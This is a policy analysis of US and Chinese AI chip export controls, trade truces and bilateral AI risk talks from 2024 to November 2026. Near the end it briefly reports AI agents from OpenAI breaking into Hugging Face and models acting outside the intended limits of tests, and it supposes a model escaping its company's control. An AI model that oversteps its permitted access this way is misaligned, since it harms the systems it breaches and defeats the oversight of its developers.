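China objects to "unilateral coercive measures", but it has built a control system much like the American one. Its Export Control Law, which took effect on 1 December 2020, requires licences for exports of military and nuclear goods and of listed items with both civilian and military uses, and it lets the government blacklist foreign buyers. The law also applies when a Chinese citizen or company provides a controlled item to a foreigner, much like the American rule on deemed exports. One article allows China to take reciprocal measures against any country that "abuses" export controls to harm China's security and interests, so Chinese officials can lawfully tighten a control because the United States has tightened one.

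A separate catalogue covers know-how, listing technologies that nobody may export and others that need a licence. In August 2020, three weeks after Trump ordered action against the video app TikTok, China added software that recommends content to users. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, then needed Chinese permission to sell the app's algorithm abroad. The Commerce Ministry has since begun scrutinising companies that leave the country. In January 2026 it announced a review of whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology.

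China's greatest advantage is in rare earths, because it refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. Since April 2025 exporters have needed licences for seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. They have to tell the Commerce Ministry who will use the goods and for what, which gives officials a detailed picture of foreign factories. The catalogue also bans exports of the technology for refining rare earths and making the magnets, even to foreign companies that are allowed to buy the magnets.

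The government also reportedly limits people's travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive to gain leverage. Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief at the request of the United States in 2018.

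China does much less to protect the models themselves. Chinese companies publish many of their strongest models for anyone to download, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs closed and restrict access from China. Open models have won Chinese companies users around the world, including in the United States, and make it easier for China to present itself as the side that shares. China guards the materials and skills in which it leads, so it gives up less by sharing its models than the United States would.

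### Why China discourages purchases of Nvidia chips

While asking the United States to loosen its controls, China has discouraged its companies from buying the chips the United States will sell. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, shortly after the Trump administration said it would allow sales of the chip. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In November, Reuters reported that China had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

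After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Trump noted the contradiction, saying that China had not approved purchases of the H200 "because they chose not to". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi, gives a Chinese explanation. It cites a Reuters report that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. But Nvidia would have to pay the American government a share of the revenue, and the chips would have to pass through the United States for testing. The paper says that this raised Chinese fears of tampering and back doors. In China's view, accepting the terms would also recognise American authority over the supply chain. Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips by 25 May, when the paper was written.

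China also has an industrial reason for caution. By the same account, Chinese-made chips accounted for more than 41 percent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025, and every H200 that Alibaba buys is a possible lost sale for Huawei. Chinese officials still wanted looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. This is the fast memory in AI chips, and Huawei needs it to make more of its own. An American negotiator who offers finished chips may therefore get little in return. Memory or chipmaking machines would interest China more, but supplying them would do more lasting damage to the American lead.

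### Where China is willing to bargain

China treats some of its own controls as negotiable, mainly in trade talks. It suspended part of its rare-earth rules in the truce of November 2025. At trade talks in Madrid in September 2025, Chinese officials also accepted a framework under which ByteDance would license TikTok's algorithm to a new American-controlled company. China had restricted the algorithm's export five years earlier. The reported travel limits are harder to bargain over, because the government has not published them as a policy.

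In AI risk talks, China has complained about American controls without publicly offering to relax its own. But its main statements, from the 2023 Initiative to Fu's speech in September 2026, do not make looser American chip controls a condition for discussing the dangers of AI.

Several Chinese experts want China and the United States to talk more about AI. Soon after the Geneva talks, Sun and Zhang (2024), in *中美人工智能领域合作的机遇与挑战*, called for regular talks to manage risks and widen agreement, though they listed geopolitical rivalry as one of the obstacles. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to the United States, told a security conference in Beijing in September 2026 that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI.

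Zhang, Yu and Li are more explicit about proceeding despite the dispute. They think the conditions for comprehensive cooperation are poor, but that the two countries can still work together on particular dangers, such as terrorists or criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Yet they also call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. Chinese negotiators can still judge American promises by the chip controls, even if the American delegation refuses to discuss them.

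## Have the controls really stayed outside negotiation?

The United States has negotiated with China over its export controls several times since the spring of 2025, but it has done so in trade talks. In return it has obtained rare-earth magnets and a pause in the trade war. Separately, it has charged chip companies for permission to sell. Nothing on the public record shows it loosening a control in exchange for a Chinese commitment on AI safety.

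### Chips for magnets

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China introduced its export licences for rare earths and magnets. Five days later, the American government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had designed this chip to stay under the 2023 thresholds. Its processing score is about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H200's, but it has a lot of fast memory, which makes it good at running trained models. American officials said they feared that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. They imposed the requirement by letter, without publishing a rule, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion.

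Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May. That month the United States and China held trade talks in Geneva and cut their tariffs for 90 days. China also promised to suspend the other measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April, which American officials understood to include the magnet licences. When licences still came slowly, the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed permission to sell chip-design software to China. Engineers use this software to lay out the billions of transistors on a chip, and the three companies supplied most of what Chinese designers used.

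The exchange came at trade talks in London on 9 and 10 June. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, who had not gone to Geneva, joined the American delegation. China agreed to approve rare-earth licences, and in early July the three software companies said that the United States had lifted its restrictions. The Americans had regained access to magnets by lifting a control that was about five weeks old. One could say that they lost nothing, since they had introduced the control to gain leverage and ended up where they had been in March.

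Officials had justified the ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China on military grounds, but two cabinet members later described its reversal as part of a bargain with China. In June Bessent told Congress that there was no exchange of AI chips for rare earths. In mid-July, after Nvidia announced that the government would grant H20 licences, Bessent called the ban a "negotiating chip" that the Americans had used in Geneva and London, and Lutnick told CNBC that "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets". Trump might have dropped the ban anyway, because Nvidia had lobbied hard against it and some officials thought that selling the H20 would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Still, the two cabinet members' statements are about as clear as public evidence of such a bargain gets.

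In August Nvidia and AMD also agreed to pay the American government for permission to sell in China, giving it 15 percent of their revenue there from the H20 and a similar AMD chip. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent. The deal was with the two American companies, and China gave nothing for it. It was also worth very little, because Chinese officials soon discouraged purchases. Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 percent of that is $7.5 million.

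### The affiliates rule and China's answer

For years, a company on the Entity List could avoid much of the effect by buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed. On 29 September 2025, BIS issued the affiliates rule to stop this. Under the rule, any company at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations faces the same restrictions as its owners. The shares add up, so if one listed company owns 30 percent of a factory and another 25 percent, the factory counts as listed too. The rule extended the controls to thousands of companies at once, and exporters had to find out who owned their customers.

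The two governments had held trade talks in Madrid only two weeks earlier, and China treated the rule as a breach of the truce. On 9 October it announced an expansion of its own export controls. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for 0.1 percent or more of the goods' value. Officials would review applications involving advanced chips or AI with potential military uses case by case. China had adopted the American practice of controlling goods made abroad and applied it to materials that almost every electronics company needs.

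Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff and new controls on "critical software". Bessent and He Lifeng worked out a settlement in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and Xi approved it in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, starting on 10 November, and reduced its tariffs. According to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), China agreed to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, resume soybean purchases and pause rare-earth controls. The pause covered the October rules but not the licence requirement from April, though the White House said that China would issue general licences to make those exports easier.

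China also suspended its December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. The United States secured this suspension by using a newer measure, the affiliates rule, as leverage, and did not lift the chip controls that had provoked the ban.

Before Busan, Trump said he might discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chips with Xi. Afterwards he said they had discussed chips but not Blackwell. The Wall Street Journal reported that his senior advisers had persuaded him not to raise the subject. So even in trade talks the Americans would not offer Blackwell, though an older chip and a rule about subsidiaries were negotiable. According to the Chinese account, Xi listed AI in Busan among several areas with good prospects for cooperation, but the settlement contained no promise about it.

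### Selling the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the American government received 25 percent. He said he had informed Xi and that Xi had responded positively, but he named no Chinese concession. BIS put the decision into a rule on 13 January 2026. The rule, published in the Federal Register (BIS, 2026), allowed case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores well below the processing limit, and AMD's MI325X scores just below it. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, scores at least 36,000 and did not qualify.

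The conditions exporters had to meet to benefit from the new policy included certifications about the chip, the buyer and the supply left for American customers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Exporters also had to identify customers in listed countries who would use the chips remotely. Companies made these promises, which concerned who would use the chips. Chinese buyers did not have to test their models for dangerous abilities or report accidents, and the Chinese government did not have to promise anything.

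The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collected its 25 percent as an import duty. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026), the new policy required chips made in Taiwan to enter the United States, where the duty was charged, before they could go to China under a licence. Introl also cites an analysis by the Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, which found that sales of 850,000 H200s would be about twice the number of equivalent chips that Chinese factories could produce in 2026.

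BIS presented the change as a way to maintain American "technological superiority". Officials who favoured the sales expected them to bring Nvidia money for research and take customers from Huawei. On that view, the United States was not making a concession and had no reason to ask China for anything. The reasoning may be wrong, but it explains why the largest loosening of the chip controls since 2022 was not part of an exchange with China. The loosening also left American negotiators with less to offer later.

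The loosening did not let Chinese companies buy advanced chips freely abroad. On 31 May 2026, after the Beijing summit, BIS issued guidance that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for these chips wherever it operates. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia*, noted that the requirement dated from 2023.

### What the truce covers until January 2027

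The one-year suspensions from Busan were due to end in November 2026, but both governments extended them by about two months. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule suspended through 10 January 2027, after which it returns automatically unless someone acts first.

China announced its extensions on 9 November, the day before the truce was due to expire. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), a Reuters report, lists them. China will keep a 24 percent tariff on American goods suspended and a 10 percent tariff in force. It will continue to waive export controls on certain critical minerals and related technologies, and will not enforce measures against 11 American companies on its list of "unreliable entities" and 16 on its export control list. The extension also covers port fees on American-linked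 ships, an investigation into shipping supply chains, and sanctions on five American-linked units of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder.

The suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony now runs to 27 January 2027, as Wang (2026) reported in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*. The Chinese government will therefore still have that ban in reserve for seventeen days after the rest of the truce expires.

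The affiliates rule is the only American export control among these measures. In the truce, the United States made no public promise about the H200, Blackwell chips or chipmaking machines, and none to refrain from new controls. But it seems to have held some back. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the administration had dropped plans to sanction China's main spy agency over a hacking campaign, and had decided against major new export controls, to protect the truce. If the report is right, part of what China received was American restraint, which is not on any list of suspended measures and which the United States could end without formally breaking an agreement.

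### The rule of November 2026

The restraint ended on 16 November 2026, when BIS released its rule on remote computing. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Chinese companies had been able to rent chips they could not buy, because BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet was not an export. It confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule leaves most of that interpretation in place and applies the licence requirement to the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre receiving advanced chips will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as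 Russia or Iran. This applies to data centres anywhere in the world.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This is the official name for the processing score that BIS uses to decide which chips to control. For a data centre, one adds up the scores of the chips that serve these customers. Nvidia's H100, the predecessor of the H200, calculates at the same speed and so has the same score of about 15,800:

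12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which covers an earlier rule, equates 790,000,000 units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or the same 15,800 units per chip. Blackwell chips count for about 40,000 units each, so the limit is about 300 of them, or slightly more than four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

This is tiny compared with the largest American data centres, but a company can do serious work with it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100. 760 such chips running continuously would take about five months to do the same training. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power for research and many smaller models, but training a 2026 frontier model would take far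 more.

BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so a company cannot avoid the limit by renting 700 chips in each of ten linked buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources and balance work as one system. A company could still use ten data centers that are not linked in this way, but training one large model across them would be slow and difficult.

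The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence for the change of use, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these existing arrangements "contestable".

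BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. ByteDance can apparently keep renting American chips to select videos, even in quantities that would require a licence if it were training a chatbot. The two uses can run on the same hardware, so BIS will have to rely heavily on what data centres report about their customers.

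A separate licence requirement covers Malaysia and four other countries with a high risk of diversion, but it exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter files reports. Microsoft can therefore still equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for a licence. BIS also made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips manufactured elsewhere, and it formally repealed a Biden-era system of worldwide chip quotas, including its control on model weights.

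BIS justified this on military and intelligence grounds, saying that rented computing power could help rivals develop weapons of mass destruction, spy through computer networks and spread disinformation. Some of these dangers overlap with the subjects of AI risk talks, but BIS proposed to address them by denying China computing power and did not mention an agreement as an alternative.

The rule leaves plenty of room for bargaining. Officials will consider data centre applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the 90-day period for existing data centres ends in mid-February. Both dates fall after the truce expires, so Bessent could offer China generous licensing in exchange for another extension, though he has not publicly suggested this.

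### Why the rule came out that week

A scandal about Nvidia probably explains the timing of the new rule better than the summit does. The week before, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to the former head of Megaspeed, a company under investigation over suspected diversion of chips to China. Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, the business that the rule restricts. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

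Bessent had complained publicly that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. BIS normally writes such rules itself, but according to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. The wording could mean that the Treasury had taken over part of export control policy, or that Commerce officials wanted someone else to answer for the rule. Either way, Bessent's department wrote a new chip control while he was leading the American side of both the trade talks and the AI risk talks.

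On the day of the release, Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments. He suggested that Lutnick might have held back the restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added that he understood "both sides of it", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Commerce and Justice Departments gave a different account, saying that Commerce was already investigating Megaspeed when Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Trump's remark shows that he considered calm relations an understandable reason to delay a control, but he was guessing at Lutnick's motives, so it does not prove that Commerce delayed for that reason.

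China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with the rule, Ganglani reported, but Xi still met Trump. They agreed to maintain the truce and set minimum guardrails for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Five days after the meeting, China announced the longer suspension of its gallium ban. A year earlier, it had answered the affiliates rule with controls that threatened factories around the world. The response may have been milder this time because China values the truce, or because the new rule hurts companies abroad more than it hurts Huawei. China may also be holding its response until January.

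### Has anyone traded a control for AI safety?

Since 2025, the United States has traded one control for magnets, suspended another as part of a wider trade settlement, and allowed sales of older chips in return for money. Someone who suspects that AI safety has played a part in these bargains could point to several cases.

The best example of an export control being negotiated is from November 2023. On 16 November, the day after Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to discuss AI risk, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the Chinese police's Institute of Forensic Science off the Entity List. BIS had listed the institute in 2020 over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. China had complained that the listing made it hard to cooperate against fentanyl, and the State Department defended the removal by citing the steps China was willing to take against trafficking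 in the drug's ingredients. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had said less than three months earlier that the United States does not negotiate on national security, but her department removed an export restriction in exchange for help with a danger to the public.

The exchange concerned drugs, and the institute had little to do with advanced computing. But the exchange shows that American officials can trade a control for a safety commitment when the control has little military value. A similar exchange in AI might involve the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that hosted Chinese and Western scientists for an AI safety meeting in March 2024. BIS put it on the Entity List a year later and has not publicly offered to remove it.

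The United States has also linked chips to promises about AI in its dealings with friendlier countries. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft said the two companies had given the American and Emirati governments binding assurances to develop and deploy AI securely and responsibly. The United States later licensed advanced chips for a data centre that Microsoft ran in the Emirates. This comes close to trading a licence for a safety commitment, although the Americans were mainly worried that the technology would leak to China.

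Biden's quota system of January 2025 used the same idea more broadly. Each country in its middle group could import chips worth 790 million units of processing performance and, as Perkins Coie explains, could double that amount by giving the United States assurances. The White House said these would cover export controls, clean energy and technology security. China was not eligible, and the Trump administration never enforced the system. Still, officials had worked out a way to exchange set amounts of computing power for promises, and the method itself could also include a promise about AI testing.

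Between the United States and China, the controls seem to have stayed outside negotiation. In November 2024 the two countries jointly stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a real commitment about AI, and the United States did not loosen its chip controls in exchange for it. Two weeks later BIS put 140 more organisations on the Entity List and restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

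The Washington summit of September 2026 is harder to judge. Trump and Xi formalised their AI dialogue there and extended the truce, which kept the affiliates rule suspended. China's tariff commission said in November that its own extensions carried out the "outcomes and consensus" of that meeting. The suspension of the affiliates rule began in November 2025, six months before the two governments agreed to the dialogue, and China kept its own measures suspended in return for the extension. Neither government has said that the dialogue or the suspension depended on the other, though one could read them as a package in which the suspension helped to secure the dialogue.

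A private understanding would not appear in any of these documents. Bessent now discusses AI, minerals and tariffs with He Lifeng, so he could have reached such an understanding more easily than the Americans who went to Geneva in 2024. Chinese officials would have less reason to keep it secret, because loosening a chip control in return for a promise on AI safety would give them the concession they have long asked for in public.

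## What have AI risk talks produced with the controls left out?

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue on AI, and promised to create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. They did not agree to limit the development of any AI system. As far as the public record shows, the Americans kept the chip controls out of all these agreements.

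### Geneva, May 2024

The Geneva meeting ended without a joint statement, as both governments had expected. Each side raised its main grievance. The Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the White House said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Americans said afterwards that the two governments should keep talking.

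American officials later blamed the poor result partly on China's choice of delegates. They said the United States sent people who understood the technology, while China sent diplomats who complained about chips. The official delegation list only partly supports this. Yang Tao, the diplomat who ran the foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese side. But the delegation also included officials from the science and industry ministries and from the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator that had led the drafting of China's rules for chatbots.

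Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, who led the American delegation, were not engineers either. Chhabra had worked on the chip controls, so he was an appropriate person for Chinese diplomats to complain to about them. China sent the officials who regulate AI, which suggests that it was prepared to discuss more than chips. But the Americans may still be right about how the meeting went, because a list of ministries does not show who did the talking.

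The two governments cooperated more easily at the United Nations. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one in July on helping poorer countries develop the technology. Neither resolution was binding. In August, after Sullivan visited Beijing, China said the two governments would hold a second round of AI talks at a suitable time, but they did not hold one before Biden left office.

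### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not affirmed this before. In May a State Department official had publicly asked China and Russia to match earlier American, British and French declarations on the subject. In September about 60 countries had endorsed a document with similar language at a conference on military AI in Seoul, but China had not.

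The statement required nothing new of the United States, whose policy already went further. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself. Suppose an AI system mistakes a satellite launch for a missile attack, and a president has ten minutes to respond to its warning. If the president orders a strike because of that false warning, the order still satisfies the Lima statement, because a human made the decision.

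The two presidents also disagreed in Lima about the controls. Xi criticised the "small yard, high fence", Sullivan's phrase for strict controls on a small number of technologies, and Biden defended American limits on advanced technology. They could still issue the nuclear statement because neither had made it conditional on resolving that disagreement.

### Beijing, May 2026

The next step came eighteen months later, when Trump visited Beijing. During the summit, Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors", such as terrorists and criminals, from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Rivals can discuss this more easily than most subjects, because neither government wants terrorists to have a model that can help design a pathogen. Bessent also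 called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead in AI, and said this lead was the reason China wanted to discuss guardrails.

If Bessent is right about China's motive, the chip controls may have helped bring China to the talks by protecting the American lead. But Bessent had an interest in saying so, and Chinese officials had been calling for talks on AI risk since at least 2023, when the gap between the two countries' models was harder to measure.

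The summit settled little, and its main result on AI was the promise of a dialogue. CSIS found the discussion of AI and chips "surprisingly muted", even though Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had joined the trip at the last minute. Trump said afterwards that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, and that Xi had replied by talking about American attacks on China. A few days before the Washington summit in September, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing* that the two governments had still signed nothing and that the licensed Nvidia chips were not being shipped.

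### The incident channel of September 2026

Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, 28 months after Geneva. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, and Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, joined them. Bessent proposed a mechanism for each government to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented it as a communication channel rather than a treaty, and said it would move the two leading AI powers "from opaque to more transparency", according to Stanciuc. Greer said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips or chipmaking machines.

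China accepted the proposed channel for AI incidents without any public concession on chips. News reports from that week leave its acceptance unclear because they appeared before China responded. Stanciuc wrote on 21 September that China had not said whether it accepted. On 26 September, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that the White House had announced an agreement and that China "did not immediately comment". Later that day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published a list of the summit's results, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, which states that the two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, is almost identical apart from its name for the technology.

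The two governments have published very little about how the channel will work. After the summit, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. On 10 November, more than six weeks later, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

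An accident that July shows what they would have to settle. About 700 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital network instead, Chinese defenders would have seen a fast, coordinated attack from American computers and might reasonably have suspected the US government. An American official could have called to say that the attack was an accident and that OpenAI was shutting the agents down, and to tell the defenders which addresses to block.

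OpenAI would first have had to tell the U.S. government quickly. Someone in Washington would then have had to decide that the incident was serious enough to report to China. A high threshold would save both governments from reporting every failed test, but it would delay the call until officials were sure the incident was serious, by which time China might already have responded. The American caller would also need to reach someone in Beijing who could pass technical details to the defenders and reassure the military. Neither government's summit text names an office to make or answer such a call.

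The texts also don't specify whether a government must give a warning or only may. Older agreements are clearer. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Each side still had to judge whether an incident met that threshold, but if it did, notification was required.

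An AI accident could also look like a military attack. At the September summit, the two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If both arrangements come into use, officials will need to know which line to call when a runaway agent enters a defence network.

In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, says that designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents would help each side learn the facts early in a crisis. Sun thinks the two governments can build such a system before they trust each other, because they only need to recognise that both are vulnerable. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, agrees that the system is feasible but questions whether the governments will use it. Harjani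 also points out that AI companies are not part of it. This is a large omission, because a company will usually be the first to know that its model has escaped.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described the dialogue most fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the planned exchanges came "without a commitment to slow AI development".

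When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American rule on rented computing power, they seemed to want different things. Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and for AI to stay under human control. Xinhua reported, in a longer account in Korean, that Trump had called for more cooperation on super intelligence, agriculture and energy. But Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

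The evidence that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" is weak. The phrase comes from a short summary by BigGo Finance, which does not describe the guardrails. According to the summary, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. Neither of Xinhua's accounts of the meeting contains the phrase "minimum guardrails". The two men may have agreed that some guardrails are desirable, but nobody has published a rule that an AI developer could follow.

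Bessent announced a more specific result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Xinhua's accounts include Xi's general remark about human control but not this agreement. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the nuclear statement. Bessent is therefore the only source for the Shenzhen agreement for now, and China could later deny it or describe it more narrowly.

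In the same interview, Bessent confirmed that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy and said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement on military AI. It is unclear whether the two governments held the exchange they had promised for November, apart from the presidents' meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

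### What the agreements require

The nuclear statement and the reported agreement on military AI mostly repeat existing policy. Since 2012, a Pentagon directive has required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". China called for human control of weapons in a 2021 position paper. Neither government would have to withdraw a weapon to comply with what Bessent described. A general who orders an attack has satisfied the requirement that a human be involved, even if the drones then choose their own targets.

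Such statements can still be useful. An officer who wants to automate a launch decision would now have to argue against a public commitment by the head of state, and another government could cite that commitment in a dispute. But neither country can check whether the other is keeping the commitment.

The dialogue and the incident channel require more of each government, which would have to tell the other things it might prefer to keep quiet. A warning could reveal that an American company had lost control of a model, or that software used in both countries had a flaw that AI could exploit. A rival might use that information before the flaw was fixed. Exchanging testing methods carries a similar risk. But these arrangements do not require either country's developers to test a model, delay its release or make it less capable.

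Bessent's protocol against non-state actors could have required more, such as security standards for companies that hold powerful models, but China's list of the September results does not include it. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said only that the two presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI".

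None of the published results limits AI development. A limit might cap the computing power used to train a model, or forbid the release of a model that tests show can help build biological weapons. Either would require at least one government to stop a company from doing something profitable, and the other government would want proof that it had done so.

### Why they have not agreed on more

Leaving out the controls may have limited what the talks produced, since China has asked for looser controls more often than for anything else. But it cannot explain why the talks produced more in 2026 than in 2024. The Americans kept the controls out in both years, yet Geneva produced no agreement in 2024, while the September 2026 summit produced a dialogue and a promised channel. The accidents of the summer of 2026 are a more likely reason for the difference. Besides the Hugging Face attack, the German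 Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists incidents in which models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot acted outside the intended limits of tests. By September, both governments had seen their own companies' models do this.

Mistrust has probably limited what the two sides offered. Twelve days before the New York talks, the National Security Agency and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China called the accusation groundless. Earlier hotlines also have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister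 declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Yet mistrust did not prevent the September agreement, even with the distillation dispute at its height. It better explains the missing details. A government that suspects its rival of stealing from its companies has a reason to keep the threshold for warnings vague, so that it can decide each time whether to call.

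Mismatched delegations explain less than American officials have suggested. In 2026 the two sides sent officials with similar ranks and jobs who could speak for their presidents, which may have helped them agree on a channel. But Bessent, Greer, He and Li are economic officials, and the people who investigate cyberattacks and test models will have to make the channel work. Some of that work may already have begun, since working-level teams continued the New York talks for another day.

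Trump's opposition to AI rules is the clearest obstacle to a limit on AI development. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and he wrote on social media that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Xi had offered a joint cap on training that month, Trump would probably have refused it whether or not the talks covered chip controls. Offering looser controls might persuade China to accept a limit, but it would give Trump no new reason to want one.

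This explanation does not cover the Biden years, because Biden's officials took the dangers of AI more seriously and still left office without securing a limit. They did not seek one in Geneva, so that meeting was unlikely to produce a treaty even if the Americans had been willing to discuss chips.

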